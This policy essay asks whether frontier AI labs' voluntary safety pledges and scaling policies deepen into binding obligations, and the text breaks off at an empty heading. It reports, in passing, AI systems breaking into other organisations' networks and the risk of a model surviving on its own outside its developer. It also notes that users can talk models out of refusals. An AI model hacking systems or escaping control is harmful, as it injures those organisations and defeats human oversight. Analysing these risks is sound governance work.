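# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments lead to deeper obligations

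## What voluntary commitments are and what would count as a ratchet

A frontier AI company, also called a lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Since 2023 these companies have made many public promises about safety that no law required. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, protect them from theft, hold them back if the safeguards are not ready, and, more recently, let outsiders watch the work from inside the company. Such promises are called voluntary commitments, and states can make them too.

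Optimists think voluntary commitments work as a ratchet, in which an earlier commitment helps cause a deeper one and going back is harder than going forward. Sceptics expect erosion, in which a company weakens, reinterprets or withdraws a commitment after making it. Some of the promises of 2026 are plainly stricter than those of 2023, but that alone does not show a ratchet, because something other than the earlier promises may have produced the later ones.

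### Joint pledges, company policies and executives' promises

Three joint pledges to governments come up repeatedly. One dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. These included security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and protection for model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House also promised an executive order and an effort at bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The companies intended the pledges to last "until regulations covering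 substantially the same issues come into force", as quoted in Mondaq's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a pledge by 16 organisations, this time including companies from the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea and China. Each promised in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below those thresholds. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts 20 in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

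On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on internal controls and audits. It created no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Companies also publish their own policies, called safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026; OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The early versions bound the companies to different degrees, as Holden Karnofsky showed in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI wrote that it would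 deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, it rated "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind listed worrying capability levels and a range of safeguards, but left itself free to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

A chief executive can also make a voluntary commitment by announcing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to taking in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. He did not wait for other companies to agree, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation and listed voluntary actions that he called first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". One of them was a delay of at least six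 weeks in training Anthropic's next model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

"Voluntary" describes how a promise comes about, and breaking one may still carry some legal risk. A legal commentary on the 2023 pledges, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive claim. The FTC judges a statement by the net impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so loose wording offers little protection. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, though most ended in settlements. Because the FTC punishes misleading statements, a company that openly withdrew its promise before acting against it would presumably be much safer.

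### How an if-then commitment works

Many of the promises in safety frameworks are if-then commitments: once a model reaches a given capability, the company must have a given safeguard in place, and it will delay if the safeguard is not ready. The Carnegie Endowment primer works through one example at length. (Karnofsky is no neutral observer here, since he helped to develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it.)

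The "if" is a tripwire. In the example, a model crosses it when it could answer a malicious person's questions well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" has two parts. Users can talk a model out of its refusals, so the company may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. Thieves who hold the weights can train the refusals away, so the company must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A company that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

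It is hard to find out whether a model has crossed the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group the laboratory alone, and see who produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as chemistry and biology questions, reasoning that a model that fails the easy task would also fail the hard one. They can also leave a margin for error by acting when the tripwire looks near.

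Part of the attraction is political. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them never can both sign, since the doubter expects to pay for little beyond the testing. But making most of the spending conditional can mislead anyone looking for a ratchet. If a company signs in 2023 and its model crosses the tripwire in 2026, it suddenly has to spend heavily on security because the condition in its original promise has been met, even though its obligation hasn't changed. To find out whether a commitment has deepened, one has to compare its terms over time as well as its costs.

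### A scale of depth

An obligation is deeper if it is more burdensome or more specific than what the company promised before, or if it adds outside checks or penalties. Sorting obligations into five levels makes them easier to compare.

| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | The company declares an aim that nobody could show it had missed | The 2023 pledge to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges |
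| Specific promise | The company names an act, and perhaps a date, so that others can see a breach | The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework before the summit in France |
| Published evidence | The company releases test results or other records that support its claim | Anthropic's public risk reports |
| Outside checking | Someone from outside the company examines the evidence | The external auditor in the 2026 Accord |
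| Legal penalty | A court or regulator can punish a breach | California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI |

Each level leaves a good deal of room for variation. For instance, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for an external auditor but names no common auditor and no single method of testing. An auditor the company picks, using a method the company likes, is a weaker check than the term "external auditor" might suggest.

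A law can also make one part of a commitment binding and leave another voluntary. According to CSIS, S.B. 53 requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator but does not require it to use one. Illinois has since approved a bill, S.B. 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory. Similarly, if a company has voluntarily promised to pause development if its safeguards fall short, a law that requires only that it publish its policy leaves that promise voluntary. Codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into binding law, therefore has to be traced one practice at a time. The binding and voluntary commitments may even be in separate documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for S.B. 53 and kept its RSP alongside it.

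### Four tests for a ratchet

A rising series of commitments counts as a ratchet if it passes four tests.

1. Depth: the later obligation is deeper than the earlier one.
2. Reversal: going back is harder than going forward.
3. Cause: the earlier promise helped cause the later obligation.
4. Refusal: the company would have refused the later obligation if someone had proposed it at the outset.

Reversal is usually expected to be hard because of audience cost, the loss of support or reputation that a leader or company suffers for publicly going back on its word. The size of that loss depends partly on the commitment's wording. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they published their reasons, so on paper they can retreat by explaining why. A pledge's survival is also weak evidence that it is hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues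 note that nobody cancelled the 2023 pledges, although President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but a promise can outlast a change of government simply because nobody finds it inconvenient enough to cancel.

The refusal test separates a ratchet from a plan. If a company intends from the start to publish a policy one year and admit auditors two years later, admitting them only carries out the plan. The distinction matters for AI because some companies claimed at the outset to want far-reaching obligations. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and the White House signatories described their own pledges as lasting until regulation arrived. A later licensing law would not count as a ratchet if those statements were sincere, but it might if they were easy to make because no law was near. Earlier resistance can help identify a ratchet,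 but only if it was resistance to the same obligation in the same form. For example, legislators struck compulsory outside evaluation from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and in 2026 six companies accepted an outside auditor in the Accord, but accepting a voluntary audit is a much smaller concession than accepting a compulsory one.

### Why a rising series does not prove a ratchet

The test of cause is the hardest to apply. For example, an invented company called Tarn climbs the whole scale at one level a year. In its first year, it declares that it cares about safety. In its second, it promises to test each new model for the ability to help with weapons. It publishes the results in the third year and lets outside auditors repeat the tests in the fourth. In the fifth, a law makes the audits compulsory, with fines.

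Perhaps Tarn's promises led to its later obligations. To keep its word, Tarn hired a testing team. The team wanted to publish its results, and reporters who had covered the promise would have noticed if nothing came out. Tarn's managers would have refused an auditor in the first year, but they came to tolerate auditors once there was a working procedure to audit, and legislators copied that procedure.

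Or perhaps the models grew more dangerous. One of them broke into a stranger's network in the third year, customers demanded proof that it would not happen again, and Tarn did whatever would satisfy them. A competitor that had never promised anything took the same steps in the same months. Or perhaps an election brought in a government that made audits a condition of public contracts, and Tarn would have stopped after its third year if the result had been different. A reader cannot tell which of these happened from the list of dates alone.

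Both rival causes appear in the real record. KTVU lists a run of incidents between July and September 2026 in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were found to have broken into other organisations' systems. The Accord, which includes a clause against unintended hacking, came at the end of that run. Amodei cited the speed of AI progress since the summer as a reason for going further. Politics also changed. CSIS describes a sharp turn from Biden's concern with safety to deregulation under Trump, then a partial turn back in April 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider government review of models before release. The resulting order in June was voluntary.

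Causes can combine, of course. An incident may supply the push while an earlier promise determines what the company does about it. What one wants to know is whether the incident would have produced the same obligation in a company without the promise, and a few kinds of evidence bear on that. Comparison is probably the best: if companies with earlier promises went further than companies without them, in the face of the same danger and the same government, the promises probably did something. xAI is a small example on the other side. It was in none of the three rounds of the 2023 pledge, yet it signed at Seoul and again in 2026, so a company can arrive at a later pledge without having made the first. (Its rivals' promises may still have drawn it in.)

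Wording can also show a link between commitments. The Seoul text repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item before adding thresholds and frameworks. This is fair evidence that the drafters built on the earlier pledge, but weaker evidence that they needed it. Timing can help too, since a step taken days after an incident was probably prompted at least partly by it. Quiet periods are also informative, because a ratchet should hold without pressure from danger or government.

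A company can score well by promising what it was already doing, so a record of compliance does not show whether voluntary commitments lead to deeper obligations. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House signatories on their public disclosures, recommended that future pledges require companies to report what they had done, partly to clarify whether the pledge had changed their behavior.

### The rival answers

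One view is that voluntary commitments can spread to other companies or develop into binding rules. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practice attracts recruits and customers until its competitors copy it. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents voluntary adoption as a way to test and refine rules that regulators could later enforce. Paul Scharre's comment in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls for binding rules rather than predicting them, saying that the first step "must lead" there.

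Another possibility is that companies drop their commitments because competition rewards those that do. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that technology follows the money and that regulation is what changes the incentives. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi).

Commitments may also delay law. This is called pre-emption by self-regulation, in which voluntary measures reduce the pressure for binding rules, intentionally or not. Within weeks of the 2023 announcement, Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* asked whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

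The remaining answer is that commitments grow only under outside pressure, with the threat of law causing the change and the promise recording it. These answers can be hard to tell apart, as a Japanese climate plan shows. According to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, companies from 58 business associations at first embraced the plan partly to avoid mandatory rules, and its non-binding targets later became commitments that industry was widely expected to meet. The apparent reasons for compliance included companies' sense of social responsibility, their relationship with the federation that ran the plan, and the continuing threat of a tax or a cap on emissions.

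## The case that limited commitments grow

People who expect voluntary commitments to grow claim only that a limited promise today makes a stronger obligation later more likely than if nobody had promised anything. The growth could come from rivals copying one another, governments borrowing what companies have tried, or changes that the promise sets off inside the company that made it. Few of these people think voluntary commitments are enough. Amodei believes only law can secure compliance across the industry, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, warned against expecting voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

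### Copying between companies

Amodei's Race to the Top, which he restated in November 2026, begins when a company adopts a responsible practice, X, and so shows its rivals that X is feasible. Some job candidates choose the company because of X, and Amodei asks those who accept offers to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate its strength because nobody directs it.

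The argument applies even to rivals that don't care about X, because they still want the recruits. Amodei admits that although rivals are under more pressure to follow a responsible company when it is also the leading one, a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if the standard at the "top" is inadequate, because Anthropic then draws its rivals into a faster race in exchange for safeguards that won't suffice.

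He also worries, though less, that people who want a job at Anthropic may name X as their reason even when it isn't, because they have to fit in there. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to recruiting. They might still adopt it, so the worry is more about whether recruits are honest than whether rivals respond. Amodei describes the pattern from his experience of recruiting thousands of people but doesn't name a practice or a rival, so outsiders would find it hard to check.

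In a recent case that outsiders can check, OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment from both, but says that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

Copying alone brings every company up to X but no further. Obligations keep rising only if the company that started then adds something new to set itself apart, such as an outside audit of X, and its rivals match that too. A company that competes hard for safety-minded recruits has more reason to take this further step than one that already hires everyone it wants.

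### From company policy to law

The first people to defend safety frameworks expected company policies to feed into law. METR, a nonprofit that works on tests for dangerous AI capabilities, was then called ARC Evals and had been advising companies on the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described what it considered realistic to hope for. Within a few months, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and developers would learn what worked by following them. Later, once several companies had field-tested their policies, regulators could draw on the practices and the people who had run them. METR expected outsiders to demand more than the companies had demanded of themselves.

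People immediately disagreed about how much METR was claiming for these policies. The original text, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, described them as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Some readers worried that this made the policies sound like a good substitute for regulation. On 26 October 2023, METR edited the post to say that it did not intend them as a substitute, "now or in the future".

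In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano predicted that such policies would make effective regulation more likely. METR credits him with much of the thinking behind them. In his view, a published policy gives critics something specific to criticize, shows lawmakers what companies already do, and makes it respectable to say that serious precautions may be necessary. He also expected companies to develop procedures that many kinds of regulation would require. He said he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were. He also said he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they would make regulation harder.

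Christiano also hoped to see Anthropic improve its RSP with better tests, audits of the company's security, independent oversight of changes to the policy, and more detail about ASL-4. (An ASL, or AI Safety Level, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic requires for models above a given capability; higher levels are stricter.) By February 2026 Anthropic had added outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, but it described the higher ASLs as still largely undefined.

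The boldest early defence was *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP. It describes a scenario in which AI companies first commit to stop scaling up their models at certain capabilities until they meet certain safety targets. Governments see the system working and turn it into binding regulation. Later, once researchers know how to verify what a model is doing inside, governments make that verification compulsory for the most dangerous models, and any company that cannot pass cannot proceed until it does. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, not as what he expected by default.

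He gave several reasons for starting with companies. He thought that early wins, even from policies with acknowledged gaps, would give advocates of AI safety more influence, just as American presidents who get legislation passed find it easier to pass more. Another reason was that governments find it easy to act when, say, 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a standard and the rest is moving ahead without it. He also pointed out that the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and that companies will give up possible future gains more readily than present ones.

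This last reason helps with the refusal test, because a company may agree in advance to a commitment it would reject if it had to act on it immediately. But once the future models arrive, keeping the commitment means giving up present gains, and a company's willingness to promise a pause in 2023 is weak evidence that it will pause when that time comes. Something else has to make the promise hard to break.

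Karnofsky's primer makes the most practical version of the case. Tests and safeguards were so immature in 2024 that a legislator who wanted to require "sufficient" security would have had few examples to follow. If companies voluntarily tried different ways of testing their models and protecting their weights, some would prove workable, and a government could then require those. Karnofsky expected many of the early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two.

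Karnofsky included an example timetable. Over the next one or two years, more companies, governments and civil-society groups would publish if-then commitments, while the early adopters learned from theirs. The emphasis would then move to formal industry standards and third-party audits. Perhaps as soon as two years out, the practices would be mature enough for policymakers to write into regulation, which he thought should be stricter than what developers would choose for themselves. Government safety institutes could help by publishing their own, more ambitious tripwires for comparison with the companies'.

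Both Karnofsky and METR accepted that an early commitment might contain an escape clause, which would let a company continue if a less careful rival was close to building something more capable. METR wanted any company that used the clause to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. The people who designed these policies relied on the embarrassment of that admission, and on laws being passed in time, to make use of the clause rare.

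In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, described the path from company policy to law as an ordinary regulatory cycle. First a company writes a policy, as Anthropic did. Governments and groups of companies then agree on broad goals, as at the White House and in Seoul. As companies work out how to meet those goals, the workable methods become industry best practice. If too few companies follow it, or it proves insufficient, governments write it into law and may add to it. As a precedent, he cites aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations and regulators later built on them.

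Wildeford adds a route that needs no new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do about the same risk. Once a safeguard becomes common in the industry, a company that skips it is more exposed to a lawsuit, even if it never promised anything. A voluntary practice can therefore acquire some legal force, though someone has to suffer harm and sue first.

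The aviation precedent is less helpful for showing that voluntary standards cause regulation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that safety practices in traditional high-risk industries evolved through learning from accidents, and aviation is one of the industries they draw on. Wildeford himself mentions the Austin Dam, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led directly to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. When accidents happen between the adoption of voluntary standards and regulation, the accidents may have produced the rules and the standards only shaped them. Wildeford also doubts that AI will allow the decades that aviation had.

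### What a published threshold does inside a company

A promise may change the company that made it before any rival or government reacts. Anthropic (2026) called this an "internal forcing function" when it announced version 3.0 of the RSP. Under an if-then commitment, once tests suggest that the next model is nearing the tripwire, its launch date depends on the safeguards. Managers who care mainly about the launch then have a reason to find people and money for the safety team.

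There is some evidence that this happened at Anthropic. Karnofsky quotes the company as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also says it developed better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to comply with ASL-3. It says it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, perhaps because they were copying Anthropic, as the Race to the Top predicts, or perhaps because any company with a model that capable would have wanted them.

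A threshold also creates jobs. According to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, two research teams are working to decide which capabilities require ASL-3, match the safeguards to the right risks, and map the capabilities that ASL-3 would be too weak to handle. The last task matters most for growth, because the company is paying people to find out where its current commitment stops being adequate. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy.

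Finally, a written commitment gives employees something to cite. An employee who thinks a launch is reckless can usually offer only an opinion, which a manager can disagree with. If the company has published a threshold, the employee can say that the launch would break the policy. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company also commits to protecting them from retaliation and to providing a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

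These mechanisms should work only where the text is specific and someone has the authority to apply it. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' frameworks and gave eight no credit for having an executive risk officer. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which gives employees little specific text to cite. Management can also change the text. Christiano noted in 2023 that, to do so, Anthropic needed only to publish the change and get its board's approval.

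Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP introduced a published roadmap of safety goals, one of which was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed goals for running them. Meeting one target led to more specific ones, as the optimists would expect. But Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as nonbinding, so the new goals are weaker promises than the old if-then commitments.

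### How far the frameworks spread

The optimists' best evidence is the number of companies that now have a safety framework. When Hubinger wrote his defence in the autumn of 2023, only Anthropic had one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
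| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks before the summit in France |
| February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks around the Paris summit |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks, now including Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia |

The count of twelve comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR correctly predicted that a second company would follow within months, and Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI.

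The dates fit Amodei's mechanism only in part. If competition for recruits had driven the copying, companies would probably have adopted frameworks at different times, as each felt the pressure. But METR's first comparison covered three policies in August 2024, and five more companies published theirs around a summit six months later, which the Seoul pledge had set as the deadline. For those five, the deadline agreed with governments probably mattered more than pressure from job candidates. An earlier voluntary promise did lead to a later document here, but the companies had pledged in Seoul to produce it, so by the refusal test this is closer to carrying out a plan than to a ratchet.

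Even the first three frameworks may have had a common source. METR introduced the concept in 2023 and was consulting with several parties about it. Anthropic thanked METR in its first RSP for "substantial advice and collaboration". Karnofsky was also urging companies to adopt the idea, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was promoting it before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Because the same advisers and government were pressing several companies at once, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks even if Anthropic had not gone first.

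Anthropic's example could still have helped. As Stelling and colleagues point out, once one company commits to a measure, others have a harder time calling it impractical. Advisers are also likely to be more persuasive if they can point to a working policy instead of only a proposal. The dates don't show how much of the effect came from the example and how much from the advice. Internal accounts of why OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted would be better evidence than Anthropic's claim of credit.

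### Whether the copies went as deep

A ratchet requires companies to strengthen their commitments as well as copy them from one another. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks shows which commitments spread most widely. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development, the most demanding commitment. Amazon and xAI, for instance, set conditions for halting deployment but not development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and a company that doesn't do this could miss that its model has crossed a threshold.

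METR recorded only whether an element was present. Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. The researchers then calculated that a company adopting the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

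That gap is a problem for the Race to the Top, because every one of those provisions was already in some competitor's published policy and could have been copied. The gap was widest in governance, where the best available provisions would have earned 75 per cent and the median company earned 20 per cent. For example, G42 had a dedicated risk committee, but nine of the other eleven companies scored nothing on that criterion. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

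The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, not what they do. Scoring also involves judgement, and a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be harsh for such a young industry. Because the scores describe a single point in time, the large gap at the end of 2025 could have been closing. But Stelling and colleagues also compared revisions and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear explanation.

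### What would count against the view

Optimists can easily explain away evidence against their case. If every company adopts a framework, they can say the idea has spread. If only some do, Hubinger and Wildeford can say that the holdouts will prompt governments to legislate. Optimists can also count a vague policy as an early win with holes to fill later. Their view is worth testing only if they specify what observations would prove it wrong, preferably with dates.

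Progress has been slower than Hubinger's version of the argument expected. A comment posted under his essay in early 2025 argued that 80 per cent of companies were unlikely to adopt reasonable policies if powerful AI was coming soon, and that American politics made durable regulation doubtful even then. Another retrospective comment said that companies had adopted voluntary policies but that regulation mostly had not followed, except perhaps in the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has since pointed to laws in California and New York that require companies to publish frameworks. Karnofsky's argument would fail if lawmakers wrote such rules without using anything the companies had learned, or if the rules never required more than publication. A more serious test is Christiano's own condition, which is whether there is evidence that companies or legislators have successfully used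 the voluntary policies as a reason not to regulate.

The internal mechanism is tested when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguard is ready. The threshold is working if the company delays the model or speeds up work on the safeguard, but if the company rewrites the threshold instead, the mechanism worked only while compliance was not too burdensome. In his 2026 reassessment, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky discussed what had and hadn't gone well. That year, Anthropic credited the RSP with stronger safeguards and with influencing rivals, but said that reaching the thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks and that government action had been slow.

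As for copying, the view would be weaker if rivals ignored a practice that was losing them recruits, or if companies facing the same dangers but little competition for talent adopted it just as fast. It would be weaker still if companies copied a retreat. After Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, hoped in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would adopt Anthropic's new public risk reports and roadmaps, but worried that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

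## The case that commitments give way to competition

Sceptics think companies keep voluntary commitments only while they lose little by doing so. If a safeguard delays a launch by three months, rivals gain those three months, even if executives mean what they promise and a published threshold helps the safety team win arguments inside the company. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word, and the company can rewrite a policy it would otherwise break. Safety frameworks may therefore have spread so widely because companies give up little by publishing them.

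The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* just after the Seoul summit in May 2024. The paper argued that companies could violate their scaling policies "without serious repercussions" and that the policies did too little to resist pressure for profit. It considered the policies useful as one layer of defence among several, but argued that campaigning for them had brought diminishing returns since the White House pledges of 2023 and that advocates should put most of their effort into binding law. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, who had argued in the *Economist* that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. The paper also suggested placing legal duties on chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers, since every AI developer needs computing power and it is scarce.

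The newsletter gave no example of a company breaking its framework, and most of the Seoul signatories had not yet written theirs. The argument was a prediction based on incentives, so it depends on how much a company loses by restraining itself and what happens to a company that stops doing so.

### What restraint costs

The companies themselves say that restraint puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost". It adds that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks the Race to the Top can counteract it. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November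 2026, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog. The blog also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

If these accounts are accurate, companies sometimes accept a substantial loss even though their rivals have not agreed to do the same. That is evidence against the crudest sceptical view, that a company always takes whatever advantage it can get. It is weaker evidence that companies keep their promises, because OpenAI and Anthropic held back when they were worried about their own models and might have done so without having promised anything. A promise is harder to keep when managers want to go ahead.

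Companies also have a reason to describe their caution as costly. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its six-week training delay made the news. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't be credited to the delay, but investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic went on releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. This did not contradict what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September, when Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported him saying that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping and that progress will continue to be rapid. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken a promise to slow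 down, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's training delay. Amodei said that the company had moved the start of training from November to January, but as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and nobody outside will see the training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it could use it for safety research. To check this, an outsider would have to know which jobs ran on the model and which were really safety research. Tech Trenches found no promise that anyone would keep or publish a log of those jobs.

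He nevertheless believes that Anthropic delayed something. In a prospectus filed in October, the company told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. The dates come from Anthropic alone, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Vague wording can hide a breach even from someone with full access. Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in Europe, made this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), a month after Anthropic published its first RSP. He noted that Anthropic called it "unlikely" that a model needing ASL-3 safeguards could survive on its own in the outside world, and asked whether this meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. If such a model did escape, nobody could say whether the company had judged the risk badly or had been unlucky.

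Campos wanted companies to state in advance the probability of a given harm at which they would stop. US nuclear regulators set a limit of this kind, requiring reactor designs to have a calculated chance of core damage of no more than one in 10,000 a year. *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also recommended verifiable risk thresholds. Engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models, so a company's estimate might be little more than a guess. Campos accepted that AI risks are harder to estimate, but thought this was a reason for more caution. Outside experts could at least dispute a stated number.

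### The power to rewrite

Campos objected most strongly to METR's escape clause for companies with less careful rivals. He called it the "white knight clause" and said it killed commitments, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they had to keep AI from becoming concentrated in a few hands. Campos doubted that a company would be deterred from using the clause by having to justify itself to its board, employees and the state. He reasoned that a government alert enough to punish the company would probably not have left it to deal with reckless rivals alone. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

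He was also unconvinced that companies would strengthen a weak first version over time, and asked for evidence that this had happened within five years in any industry. He expected AI companies to lobby for laws based on weak policies, and thought legislators would struggle to tell weak policies from strong ones because the difference lay in technical details.

Evan Hubinger, who had defended the policies a few weeks earlier, replied under the post that he also considered them insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was over whether writing the policies into law would make better laws easier to pass later. He believed it would, because AI's growing economic importance would give legislators many chances to return to the subject. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before legislators had time to return to it.

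In 2023 it was unclear whether companies would strengthen or weaken their policies when they used their power to rewrite them. Anthropic has since used that power to remove its promise to pause. A rewrite can improve a policy, and a company that discovers a flaw should be able to correct it. But the company decides what counts as a flaw, often just when the existing policy has become burdensome.

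### When it pays to keep a promise

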